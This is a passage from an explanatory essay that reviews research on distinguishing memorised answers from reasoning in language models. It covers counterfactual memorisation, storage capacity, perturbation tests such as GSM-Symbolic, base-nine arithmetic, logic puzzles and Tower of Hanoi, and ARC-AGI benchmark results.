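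Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, applied the definition to text. Retraining once for each document was infeasible, so they trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of roughly 100 models and not in that of the other 300. A document's score was the difference between the two groups' accuracy at predicting its next token. A report in all capital letters scored 0.65, while a stock-market notice written from a template scored 0.04 because the models not trained on it had trained on many similar notices.

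Among documents with near-copies, the score tended to fall as the number of copies rose (a correlation of −0.39). Zhang and colleagues intended this, because they wanted to ignore common knowledge such as "Paris is a city in France" and find details that come from a single source. But it causes a serious error when the score is used to tell recall from reasoning. If thousands of documents give the capital of France, leaving one out changes almost nothing and the score is about 0.99 − 0.99 = 0, even though the model almost certainly recalls the answer. One could instead leave out every document that contains the fact, but the experiment by Liu and colleagues shows how hard it is to find all the near-copies.

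The opposite error can happen too. If only one training document explains how to carry in base twelve, and it ends with a worked sum, models trained on it might get that sum right 90% of the time and models trained without it 30%. The score would be 0.6, the difference between the two, whether the models had stored the sum or learned the rule and applied it. Counterfactual memorisation shows that an answer depends on a document, but not what the model took from it.

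Training hundreds of language models at today's sizes is also impractical. The ratio used by Tiwari and colleagues needs only one model, and on 50 passages it correlated at 0.71 with counterfactual scores. Influence functions avoid retraining by estimating the effect of leaving out an example.

Another reasonable measure of memorisation can give quite different results. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) adds an output to an image classifier and trains it to predict a random label for each training image. Because the labels are random, the classifier can learn them only by remembering the individual images. On a standard set of photographs, this measure showed no correlation with Feldman's scores. The paper's explanation is that Feldman's score, unlike accuracy on random labels, partly reflects how well a model generalises from the other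 images.

### Whether the answers would fit

The third approach compares the storage that a table of answers would need with what the weights can hold. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure storage in bits. One bit is enough to record a choice between two equally likely possibilities. They compare the probability that the trained model gives to a piece of text x with the probability from a reference model, which stands for what one could predict from general knowledge:

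mem(x) = log₂ [ max(p_model(x), p_reference(x)) / p_reference(x) ]

If the reference model gives x a probability of 1/1,024 and the trained model gives it 1/2, the ratio is 512, or 2⁹, so the trained model has memorised 9 bits about x. If the reference model gives x an equal or higher probability, the trained model has memorised no bits about x.

The reference model is meant to remove what a model could have worked out. Morris and colleagues use the example of 2¹⁰⁰, a 31-digit number. A language model should be able to do simple arithmetic, so they don't want to count a correct answer as memorised just because it appeared in the training data. But in their experiments on real text, the reference was a model trained on more data, which may also have stored the 31 digits. Both models would then be recalling the number, and the measure would count that recall as generalisation.

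"How much do language models memorize?" measured a model's total capacity using random data, which contains no general knowledge to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. A token therefore carries 11 bits and a sequence 704, and there are no patterns that would allow compression. The paper trained small GPT-style models on larger and larger collections of these sequences until the total memorised stopped growing. The limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter (essentially, per weight). Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

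Other experiments give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per parameter for invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar procedure with random labels and found about 0.8. The number evidently depends on the type of model, the data and the training, so 3.6 is not a universal constant.

For sums, the uncertainty about how many bits a parameter can store hardly matters. The sum of two whole numbers from 0 to 99 lies between 0 and 198, so each answer fits in 8 bits and a table of all 10,000 answers takes 80,000 bits. Storing the table would take about 22,000 parameters at 3.6 bits per parameter, or 100,000 at 0.8. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, so the table would fit easily.

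There are 10²⁰ × 10²⁰ = 10⁴⁰ pairs of numbers with up to twenty digits, and the sum of each pair takes up to 68 bits. A table of all the sums would need 6.8 × 10⁴¹ bits, or about 2 × 10⁴¹ parameters. A model with a trillion parameters could hold about 50 billion of the sums, or about one in every 2 × 10²⁹. So, as with ten-digit sums, a model that gets most randomly drawn sums of such numbers right without a calculator can't be retrieving whole answers.

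The sums must be drawn at random because a model can store a particular twenty-digit sum that appears on many web pages, and a tester who chose that sum would learn nothing from a correct answer. A model that succeeds on random sums may still be combining stored sums of single digits. It could also save space by storing 36 + 59 and 59 + 36 as one entry, but the more it uses regularities like this, the less it is just looking answers up. For questions that come in very large families, the capacity argument is therefore good evidence about whether a model recalled an answer or produced it another way. It doesn't show whether the model applied a known rule or derived one.

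### How much context each step needs

Another definition concerns the text a model writes before its answer. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) calls a process step-by-step if the next token depends on only a few recent tokens, and pattern recognition if it depends on a large amount of earlier text. Pattern recognition here means giving similar outputs for similar inputs. The paper treats the two as ends of a spectrum. Neither is quite the same as retrieval, though pattern recognition may seem closer.

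If the next token depends only on the last c tokens, every possible chain of thought is a path through a de Bruijn graph. Each node is a sequence of c tokens, and each edge leads to the node formed by dropping the first token and adding a new one at the end. For example, if the only tokens are 0 and 1 and c is 4, adding 1 to 0110 leads to 1101. A complete chain of thought runs from a starting node to an answer node. The graphs in the paper have no loops, so every path ends.

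Different paths can share edges, so a few edges can form many paths. Suppose a graph has twenty stages with two nodes each, and every node has an edge to both nodes of the next stage. The graph has 19 × 4 = 76 edges but 2²⁰ paths from the first stage to the last, which is more than a million. A model that has learned the 76 edges can follow any of these paths, including those that were not in its training data.

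Nadgir and colleagues prove a limit on how many examples it takes to see enough of the edges. Draw complete paths at random, all with equal probability, and call a path covered once each of its edges has turned up in at least one example. If |E| is the number of edges and P_ε is the expected number of examples needed to cover all but a fraction ε of the paths, then

P_ε ≤ |E| / ε

In the graph with 76 edges, covering 95% of the paths takes at most 76 / 0.05 = 1,520 examples on average.

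The proof starts from the probability that t examples all miss a given edge, which is (1 − q)ᵗ if a share q of all paths uses that edge. A missing edge leaves at most a share q of the paths uncovered, so the expected uncovered share after t examples is at most the sum of q(1 − q)ᵗ over all edges. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a fraction ε or more is still uncovered is at most this sum divided by ε. Adding these limits for t = 0, 1, 2 and so on gives an upper limit on the expected number of examples. For each edge, the terms q(1 − q)ᵗ add up to 1, so the total is |E| / ε.

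The theorem covers only which edges appear in the data, so Nadgir and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial graphs to test whether a model learns them. The models needed roughly seven examples per edge to reproduce 95% of the paths, fewer than the twenty the theorem allows. In some cases the training data contained only about one in 10¹¹ of all the paths. The models needed more examples when the researchers relabelled the tokens differently at different positions, which hid the shared steps but kept the underlying structure. This suggests that the models had learned particular transitions between tokens rather than the structure behind them.

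A model can produce a path it has never seen from steps it has seen. This is generalisation, and it means the model had not stored the whole path. But the model may have retrieved every step, or applied a known rule at each one. The theory does not require the model to derive a new rule.

The researchers also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to solve equations such as −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. One version of the training text listed only the operations: subtract 10 from both sides, divide by −4, subtract 13, divide by 2. Another version also gave the new equation after each operation, which was −4(2x + 13) = −132, then 2x + 13 = 33, then 2x = 20, then x = 10. They call each of these equations a state, because a solver who has it can forget everything before it. The interval k is the number of operations between one state and the next, so k = 1 means a state follows every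 operation and k = ∞ means there are no states.

With k = 1, the model got 97.3% of the answers right. With k = ∞ it got 58.7%, hardly better than the 56.4% of a model trained to answer without written steps. For k = ∞, 16.6% of the correct answers followed an incorrect derivation, compared with none for k = 1. When a solution contained a state inserted from a different problem, models with a small k tended to ignore the earlier text and solve the inserted equation, which is good evidence that they were relying on recent tokens.

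This reliance made them easier to disturb. When the researchers replaced each operation with a random one with 20% probability, the k = 1 model gave 333 correct answers and the k = ∞ model gave 473. The k = 1 model often passed an error from one state to the next, although a solver could have undone each random operation and continued.

In another experiment, models answered questions about where characters in a story believed objects were. Models that wrote out the current state after each event scored 86.6%, while models that retold the events at similar length without giving the full state scored 43.8%. The benefit therefore didn't come just from writing more.

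Nadgir and colleagues conclude that the k = ∞ models rely on pattern recognition. That is plausible, but low accuracy doesn't establish it, because a model that tracked the equation internally but often made mistakes would also do badly. The bare list of operations doesn't establish it either, since a person who solved the equation mentally might write down the same list.

The researchers tested whether larger models can reason from limited context by letting Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B attend only to the whole question and the most recent part of their own reasoning. The table shows how many recent tokens each model needed to keep 75% of its normal accuracy, and how well Qwen3-14B did with the same number of earlier tokens chosen at random.

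| Benchmark | Tokens needed, 14B | Tokens needed, 32B | Share of normal accuracy with random tokens, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 70 | 40 | 0% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 400 | 400 | 2% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 900 | 600 | 27% |

Correct solutions were longer than 992, 4,027 and 6,054 tokens respectively, so the models did not need direct access to most of what they had written. They may still have had some indirect access, because a model computes its internal vectors for a recent token while attending to the tokens just before it, and those vectors can carry forward information from tokens outside the window.

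These results are also compatible with recall. A model that had stored the answer to a GSM8K problem would need only the question, which always remained visible. The control with random tokens makes recall less likely to be the full explanation, since the question was visible there too and accuracy fell to zero. But taking away the last few words a model has written may prevent it from writing coherent text, in which case it couldn't report even a remembered answer.

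Recitation is a harder problem for the definition. A few consecutive words of a famous speech are often enough to determine the next one, so a model that recites the speech from memory can depend on very little context and count as reasoning step by step. Consistent with this, Dentan and colleagues found that the last layers of the model relied mainly on links between neighbouring tokens in their "Recall" passages. Conversely, a mathematician whose proof depends on a result from many pages earlier would fall towards the pattern-recognition end simply for not writing the result out again.

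### Four answers compared

The table applies the definitions to the continuation of a famous speech, a common fact, a multiplication and a newly invented logic puzzle. We assume that the model gets all four right and that the first three appear many times in its training data.

| Answer | Extractability | Counterfactual memorisation | Capacity | Dependence on context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The words after "Four score and seven years ago" | Retrieved | Not memorised, because other copies remain | A stored answer would fit | Step-by-step, if a few words determine the next |
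| The capital of France is Paris | Retrieved | Not memorised, because other copies remain | A stored answer would fit | Little context, but only one step |
| 7 × 8 = 56 | Retrieved | Not memorised, because other copies remain | A stored answer would fit | Little context, but only one step |
| A new logic puzzle, with written working | Not extractable, because it isn't in the training data | No score, because there is nothing to leave out | A table can't fit if the puzzle comes from a large enough family | Either, depending on how often the working restates the situation |

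The first two definitions give opposite results for the speech, the capital and the multiplication. Neither result for 7 × 8 would change if the model had added seven eights instead of remembering 56. The answer would still count as retrieved under extractability because the text matches, and the counterfactual score would still be about 0.

The new puzzle is the only case where first-principles reasoning is a serious possibility. Suppose it is about three people who each either always lie or always tell the truth. A model could go through all eight combinations and cross out the contradictory ones, using a method it knows from other puzzles. It could also work out that method from what lying and telling the truth mean. The verdicts in the last row would be the same either way, because none of the definitions depends on whether the model already had the method.

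## Testing by changing the problem

Researchers can look for recall without access to a model's weights or training data. In a perturbation test, they change a question and check whether the model still answers correctly. If a model answers 95 to 36 + 59, and still answers 95 when the question becomes 36 + 58, it is probably repeating a stored answer. If it gets 36 + 59 right but can't answer "What is 59 more than 36?", it may have stored an answer that it recalls only when it sees the original wording.

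If a model answers a question correctly but fails when the question is reworded, this suggests very rigid recall. Passing is only weak evidence against recall, because a model that is good at language may recognise the reworded question and recall the same answer. Editing the question so that the correct answer changes is a stricter test, but the model could have stored the new answer too, for example 36 + 58 = 94. The edited question should therefore come from a set too large to store, such as sums of random twenty-digit numbers.

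### Choosing and checking an edit

A good edit changes the answer but keeps the method and the difficulty roughly the same. If a tester replaced 36 + 59 with a sum of eight-digit numbers, the model would have more chances to make a mistake. The tester also has to make sure the new question has an answer. In a question about sharing 12 sweets equally among 4 children, changing the 12 to 13 would leave no whole-number answer.

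In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, into templates by replacing names and numbers with variables. Each template had conditions, for example that a division must give a whole number, and the new numbers stayed close to the original range. They used software to confirm that the original numbers met the conditions and gave the original answer. They then read ten generated versions of each template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

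A tester also needs the model's score on the original questions as a baseline. A score of 60% on the edited questions is striking only if the model did much better on the originals, say 95%. It also helps to know whether the model understood any new instructions and how much the same edit affects people's scores.

### Addition in base nine

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed one of the usual assumptions in each of 11 kinds of task and called the new versions counterfactual tasks. For arithmetic, they changed the base. In base nine, 36 + 58 is 105, because 6 + 8 is fourteen, written 15, and 3 + 5 plus the carried 1 is nine, written 10. A model that still adds in base ten answers 94.

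When GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, reasoned step by step, it got 98.2% of two-digit sums right in base ten and 38.6% in base nine. It was also asked which number comes after a given one in base nine, where 20 follows 18. It got 90% of these questions right, so misunderstanding the instruction explains only a small part of the drop. It did better on sums in base eight (60.2%) and base sixteen (74.0%), which are more common in writing than base nine.

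A chess test gave a similar result. GPT-4 was right 87.8% of the time when judging whether a four-move opening was legal. When the knights and bishops swapped starting squares, its accuracy fell to 53.6%, little better than chance, although it could identify where the pieces stood.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models rely partly on procedures that work only under the usual conditions. Using such a procedure is different from recalling answers, but a model that always carried at ten would fail in base nine just as one with a stored base-ten table would. The gap in performance between the two bases is therefore evidence of how general the model's competence is, but much weaker evidence of whether it was recalling or inferring.

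It may also overstate the difference. Sums in base nine have more digits on average, so they are slightly harder. When the researchers put 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy in base nine rose from 38.6% to 88.4%. Its weights hadn't changed, so it had been capable of much more than its first score suggested. But the examples demonstrated the procedure, so the improvement is evidence that GPT-4 could apply a rule it had just seen, not that it could derive one. All of these scores are from 2023 models and are a poor guide to what current models can do.

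### New numbers in old questions

Mirzadeh and colleagues made a smaller change than switching bases. They generated 50 versions of each of their 100 school questions, with new names and numbers. They also made versions with extra clauses. One question asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The answer is $31. Adding a clause that lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes changes the answer to $24, and adding a second clause that takes 25% off bills over $10 changes it to $18.

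GSM-Symbolic also includes a set of problems with an added clause that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis in total, but several models subtracted the five smaller ones and answered 185.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

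| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9B-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama3-8B-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the names and numbers in the questions lowered most models' accuracy by a few points but barely affected GPT-4o's. Changing the numbers had a larger effect than changing the names. We'd expect this if some models had seen the original questions in training, which Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest as one explanation. The drops are small, though. An accuracy of 85% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so Phi-3-mini's drop of 4.3 points could be chance. Ivanova and colleagues objected to the original statistical test on similar grounds,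 and Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the differences are not significant under the assumptions their critics prefer.

The extra clauses caused much larger drops in the small models' scores, but they also made the questions harder. The clauses hardly lowered the scores of o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length.

The irrelevant clause lowered every model's accuracy. The models weren't recalling 185, since nobody had stored it as the answer to the kiwi question. A better explanation is that they had learned to use every number in a question, because school questions rarely include one the pupil doesn't need. Mirzadeh and colleagues call this pattern matching, meaning that a model imitates solution steps from similar questions in its training data. They conclude that current models are not capable of genuine logical reasoning. That goes too far for GPT-4o and o1-preview,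 which still got most of these questions right. A model that used every number in an operation would have got nearly all of them wrong.

### Knights and knaves

Logic puzzles make it easier to change an answer without changing the difficulty. In a knights and knaves puzzle, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Ann says that Ben is a knave, and Ben says that he and Ann are of the same kind. If Ann were a knave, Ben would be a knight making a false statement, which is impossible. So Ann is the knight and Ben is the knave. If Ben instead says that he and Ann are of different kinds, the answer is reversed. Ann can't be a knight, because Ben would then be a knave telling the truth, so Ann is the knave and Ben is the knight.

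Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, wrote a program that generates such puzzles, solves them, and changes a statement so that the solution is different. They score memorisation as

score = accuracy × (1 − consistency)

where consistency is the share of correctly solved puzzles that the model also solves after the change. Say a model solves 90 out of 100 puzzles, and 36 of those 90 after the change. Its consistency is 36/90 = 0.4 and its score is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. In other words, it could solve 54 of the 100 puzzles only in their original form.

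A model can get a positive score without having memorised anything. If it solves any puzzle of a certain size, seen or unseen, with probability p, it will solve the original and fail the changed version with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. Xie and colleagues trained Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on about 1,000 puzzles of each size, and found scores of around 0.5 on the eight-person puzzles from the training set. Unreliable reasoning alone can't explain a score that high. Scores were also generally higher on training puzzles than on new ones, as we'd expect if the models had memorised some of the training puzzles.

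The models did better when the researchers only reworded a puzzle than when they changed its logic, so a test that used only rewording would have missed much of the memorisation. But accuracy fell almost to zero when the rewording made knights lie and knaves tell the truth, perhaps because the models associate knights with honesty. Like GPT-4 in base nine, they seem to have applied the usual convention even though the prompt specified a different one.

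The same training also made the models better at puzzles they hadn't seen. GPT-4o-mini solved almost no eight-person puzzles at first. After training on 10,000 of them with answers but no working, it solved 52% of new ones. Guessing would solve one in 256. Training on puzzles of one size usually helped with other sizes too.

The memorisation score can rise while a model gets better at handling changes. A model with an accuracy of 0.5 and a consistency of 0.2 scores 0.4. If its accuracy rises to 1 and its consistency to 0.5, its score rises to 0.5. Something similar happened with Llama3-8B, which became more consistent during training as its score rose. We can therefore conclude from a high score that a model has memorised particular puzzles, but not that it has failed to learn how to solve them.

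Without special training, the best ordinary models of 2024 solved at most 11% of eight-person puzzles. OpenAI's o1 solved 86% of them, and 67% of 18-person puzzles. There are about 10²⁴ possible eight-person puzzles, so o1 can't have been looking up whole answers. It must have used some procedure, though it may have learned that procedure from the many textbooks that explain how to solve these puzzles.

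### Making the puzzle larger

A tester can also keep the rules of a puzzle and make it bigger. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues did this with four puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper from Apple. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

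Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi almost every time. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and with more disks their accuracy fell to about zero. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although most were well below their length limit. They mostly failed River Crossing with just three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that the models had not developed a general ability to solve planning problems.

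Critics replied that the models had run into limits of the test. Solving the puzzle with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves. Even at five tokens a move, listing them would take more than twice the 64,000 tokens the models could write. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports preliminary tests in which several models were very accurate on 15 disks when asked for a short program that prints the moves. But the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so a model could have recalled the whole program from its training data. The result shows that the models could produce the method, but not whether they could have worked it out without recalling it.

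*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, another 2025 reply, points out that some of the River Crossing puzzles have no solution. It rightly counts this as a serious flaw in the design, because a model can't pass an impossible test.

Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped towers of more than 12 disks and River Crossing with six or more pairs, but most of the failures remain. With eight disks, the models typically made their first mistake around move 40, long before they could have reached their output limit. They were already failing at River Crossing with three pairs.

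Another objection is that long solutions give small errors more chances to occur. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will finish 31 moves without a mistake about 73% of the time, but 255 moves only about 8% of the time. Its accuracy would collapse without any change in how it works. In reply, Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 so that it always chose the most probable token, and it still failed at eight disks. This rules out random token choice as the cause, but not mistakes in the model's computation. Claude's errors are better evidence against the objection. Claude got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12, which a constant error rate doesn't predict.

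The models did no better when the prompt included the algorithm. Recall is therefore mostly irrelevant to their failure, since a model given the rule doesn't need to remember or derive it. The models lacked the ability to apply a rule reliably for hundreds of steps.

The reason they failed so early at River Crossing is less clear. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the larger versions are rare on the web and so seldom appeared in the models' training data. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* argues that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule while other puzzles require a search. Both explanations may be right. A researcher could test the first by inventing a puzzle with the same structure as the Tower of Hanoi but an unfamiliar story and rules, and checking whether the models fail sooner on it.

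### The same edits on people

Mirzadeh and colleagues write that the results of a pupil who really understood the mathematics wouldn't be expected to vary so much when only the names in a question change. Studdiford and Lupyan tested this kind of assumption in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), using everyday problems about causes, objects and directions. They gave 142 people and 46 language models short stories with a blank and two possible words to fill it. In one, Chicago is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the reader has to say whether Chicago is now north or south of Ali. The answer is still north, and replacing Chicago with a painting shouldn't change it.

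People got 71% of the answers right. On problems about compass directions, they scored 64% when the landmark was far away, like a city, and 58% when it was nearby, like a painting. They scored 92% at recognising that an action had changed an object's state and 79% at recognising that it hadn't.

Models tended to have difficulty with the same problems as people. Studdiford and Lupyan divided the problems into 22 groups by topic and format. Across these groups, human accuracy correlated at 0.89 with the results of Gemma-4-12B, the model that resembled people most. Gemma-4-12B was right only 61% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90% and 87%, well above the human average, but their answers resembled people's less.

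The largest effects came from a second set of stories in which only an irrelevant word changed. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people said the coffee gets colder. When the coffee was replaced with stew, fewer than 1% said the stew gets colder. In a separate retest, people tended to repeat their earlier mistakes and defend them, so carelessness isn't the main explanation. But they may have understood the story differently from the researchers. If stew is on the table and somebody turns on the stove, it is reasonable to assume they are about to heat the stew, so the near-unanimous "wrong" answer probably has more to do with the question than with people's ability to reason.

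The researchers then looked inside the models for the source of these effects. They rewrote each problem in six ways. Three changed the relevant relation, such as replacing north with south, and three changed only irrelevant content, such as replacing a painting with a mountain. While the model worked on the original problem, they replaced one attention head's output with the same head's output from a rewritten version, and measured how far the model's preference between the two answers shifted. They call a head content-sensitive if the irrelevant changes had more effect, and abstraction-sensitive if the relevant ones did.

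When Studdiford and Lupyan silenced the most content-sensitive heads in Gemma-4-12B, its answers quickly became less like people's. Silencing abstraction-sensitive heads had less effect than silencing heads chosen at random. The content-sensitive heads also mattered most in the combined results from 15 models. The researchers conclude that people and language models both do much of their everyday causal reasoning by pattern matching, by which they mean responding to everything in a situation rather than to its abstract structure.

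The evidence about the models is fairly strong, but the randomly chosen heads weren't matched for layer. Content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, where damage can disturb every later layer, so position could account for part of the difference. The evidence about people is indirect, because two systems can make the same errors for different reasons. The researchers also couldn't inspect the most accurate models, which may work differently.

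An edit that should make no difference often changes people's answers as well as models', so a changed answer doesn't prove that a model can't reason any more than it proves that a person can't.

### Scrambling the evidence

When an answer should depend on evidence the model has just received, a tester can change the evidence and keep the question the same. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* with an AI agent built on Claude Opus 4.1. The agent analysed circuits, which are sets of connected model components that together carry out a computation. It ran experiments on each component and then described its function. One of the circuits was the well-known GPT-2 Small circuit that supplies "Mary" in the sentence about John and Mary.

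The agent did fairly well at reproducing the published explanations. But when Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the "Mary" circuit directly, with no experiments, it listed the attention heads by number and explained their roles, so it could have written its reports from memory. This wasn't obvious from the reports, because Claude hadn't said that it recognised the task, mostly used different terms from the original paper, and made mistakes despite knowing the published findings.

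To find out whether the agent was using its experiments, the researchers mixed the real results with a randomly shuffled copy:

result shown to the agent = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

At α = 0 the agent saw the real data, and at α = 1 it saw only noise. Accuracy dropped sharply once α went above 0.7. If the agent had been reciting the published answer, α should have made no difference, so it was relying on the experiments to a considerable extent.

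Below that level, accuracy hardly changed. Haklay and colleagues suggest that the agent either fell back on memory or could still make out the real pattern. The second explanation is possible even at α = 0.7. If the real results keep pointing to the same word while the shuffled ones point to different words, an agent can find the real pattern by comparing several experiments. Repeating the test on an unpublished circuit would help decide between the two explanations. If accuracy fell sooner there, memory had probably helped with the well-known circuit.

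### What a failure or a pass shows

A failure is direct evidence of recall only if the model gives the old answer to the new question. Accuracy figures count all wrong answers alike, so the answers themselves are worth reading. For example, 36 + 58 is 105 in base nine. A model that answers 94 has added in base ten, while one that answers 104 has probably just slipped.

Other failures can mean that the model's skill is narrow, for example because it uses a rule that works only in base ten, or that the edited task is harder than the original. Putting the rule in the prompt helps distinguish these causes. GPT-4 improved greatly in base nine after seeing worked examples, which suggests that much of its trouble was finding or using the right rule. The models that already had the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi still failed, so they had trouble carrying it out.

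If a system correctly answers questions chosen at random from a very large family, it isn't relying on a fixed stored answer. This test can't distinguish rule-based inference from first-principles reasoning, because researchers deliberately keep the method the same when they edit the questions. To distinguish them, researchers need problems that have no ready method, including some that nobody has yet solved.

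## Testing for reasoning from first principles

Researchers have three ways to give a model a problem for which it has no ready rule. They can invent rules that nobody has written about, train a model on text from before a discovery and see whether it makes the discovery, or use a problem that nobody has solved.

### Finding a rule instead of reading it

Suppose a tester asks a model for sums in base twelve without mentioning the base. In one version of the test, the tester states the rule "carry at twelve". In the other, the tester gives only examples, such as 7 + 8 = 13 and 9 + 5 = 12, and the model has to find the rule. In both versions, the tester then asks for 36 + 59, which is 93. A model that fails only the second version can apply the rule but has trouble finding it.

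The two scores also give an estimate of how often the model finds the rule:

share of rules found = (accuracy with examples only) / (accuracy with the rule stated)

The model's accuracy is 36% when it has to find the rules and 90% when it reads them, so it finds about 40% of the rules. This estimate assumes that it never gets an answer right by luck, and that it applies a rule it has found as well as one it has read.

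But a model can find a rule without deriving it, by selecting it from a family of rules it has already learned. For example, a model that has learned how carrying works in every base needs the examples only to identify this base as twelve. A better test would use rules that don't belong to a familiar family.

ARC-AGI, a series of tests devised by the researcher François Chollet, is meant to test for reasoning from first principles. In its first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. For example, the largest shape might turn red, or every shape might fall to the bottom.

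*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports a top score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2 in the 2025 competition. A year later, four teams passed 85% and the winner reached 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). These systems run offline on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard, using four graphics processors for at most twelve hours. Its agents write a program for each puzzle's transformation, then test and revise it.

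ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, tests models on games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and a list of allowed actions, but no rules and no goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs on each level compared with people new to the game. To get 100%, a model must finish every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. The best verified score for a leading model was 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July.

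Scores are now much higher, but they depend heavily on the software around the model. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. A "provider adapter" also preserves the model's reasoning between requests.

| Model | Standard setup | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

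Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score in the standard setup, 81.2%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra's two runs cost about $26,000 and $19,000. With less reasoning per move, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% in the standard setup, and the run cost $48,000 because the model needed more moves.

A model's weights are the same in both setups, so a low score in the standard one doesn't show that the model can't find rules. It may have found a rule and then lost track of it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an earlier case in which GPT-5.6 Sol scored badly on these games even though it had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics. Its score tripled when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and condense long histories.

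The high scores are more informative. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels, which a player acting at random could hardly do. It also wrote down the games' mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand. The games used for scoring were unpublished, so the model is very unlikely to have stored the solutions. It must have worked out how each game behaved from a few observations.

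It's less clear where its hypotheses came from. ARC puzzles are designed to require only a few basic notions, which a system can learn in advance. Vakde points out in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that the practice puzzles for the original ARC-AGI contain every concept needed for the evaluation puzzles. Chollet and colleagues think that the reasoning of leading models still depends on how much relevant knowledge they have, and that this leads to new kinds of contamination. In 2025, ARC Prize reported that a model had matched the numbers in a puzzle to ARC's usual colours, although the prompt didn't mention colours. The model had evidently learned about the test's format, even if it had never seen that puzzle.

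AlexNot, which Case and Danger describe in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, is a useful comparison for language models because we know how it works. It has no neural network and no training text. It tries many small programs, guided by pattern-matchers that its makers wrote, and prefers short programs that reproduce the examples. It solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation for $0.000035 per puzzle. So a system can discover some unfamiliar rules by searching through combinations of parts it already has. A language model could do the same on a larger scale, with parts from its training data.

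ARC also tests a different kind of reasoning from deriving the carrying rule, which follows with certainty from what addition is. More than one rule would fit the examples in an ARC puzzle, so the solver has to choose the most plausible one. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can find a new rule from observations, but weaker evidence that it can derive one from premises. The ARC Prize Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

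### Training on the past

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model only on text from before 1911 and seeing whether it can come up with general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915. The test is appealing because we know the right answer, and we know it could be found with the knowledge of the time.

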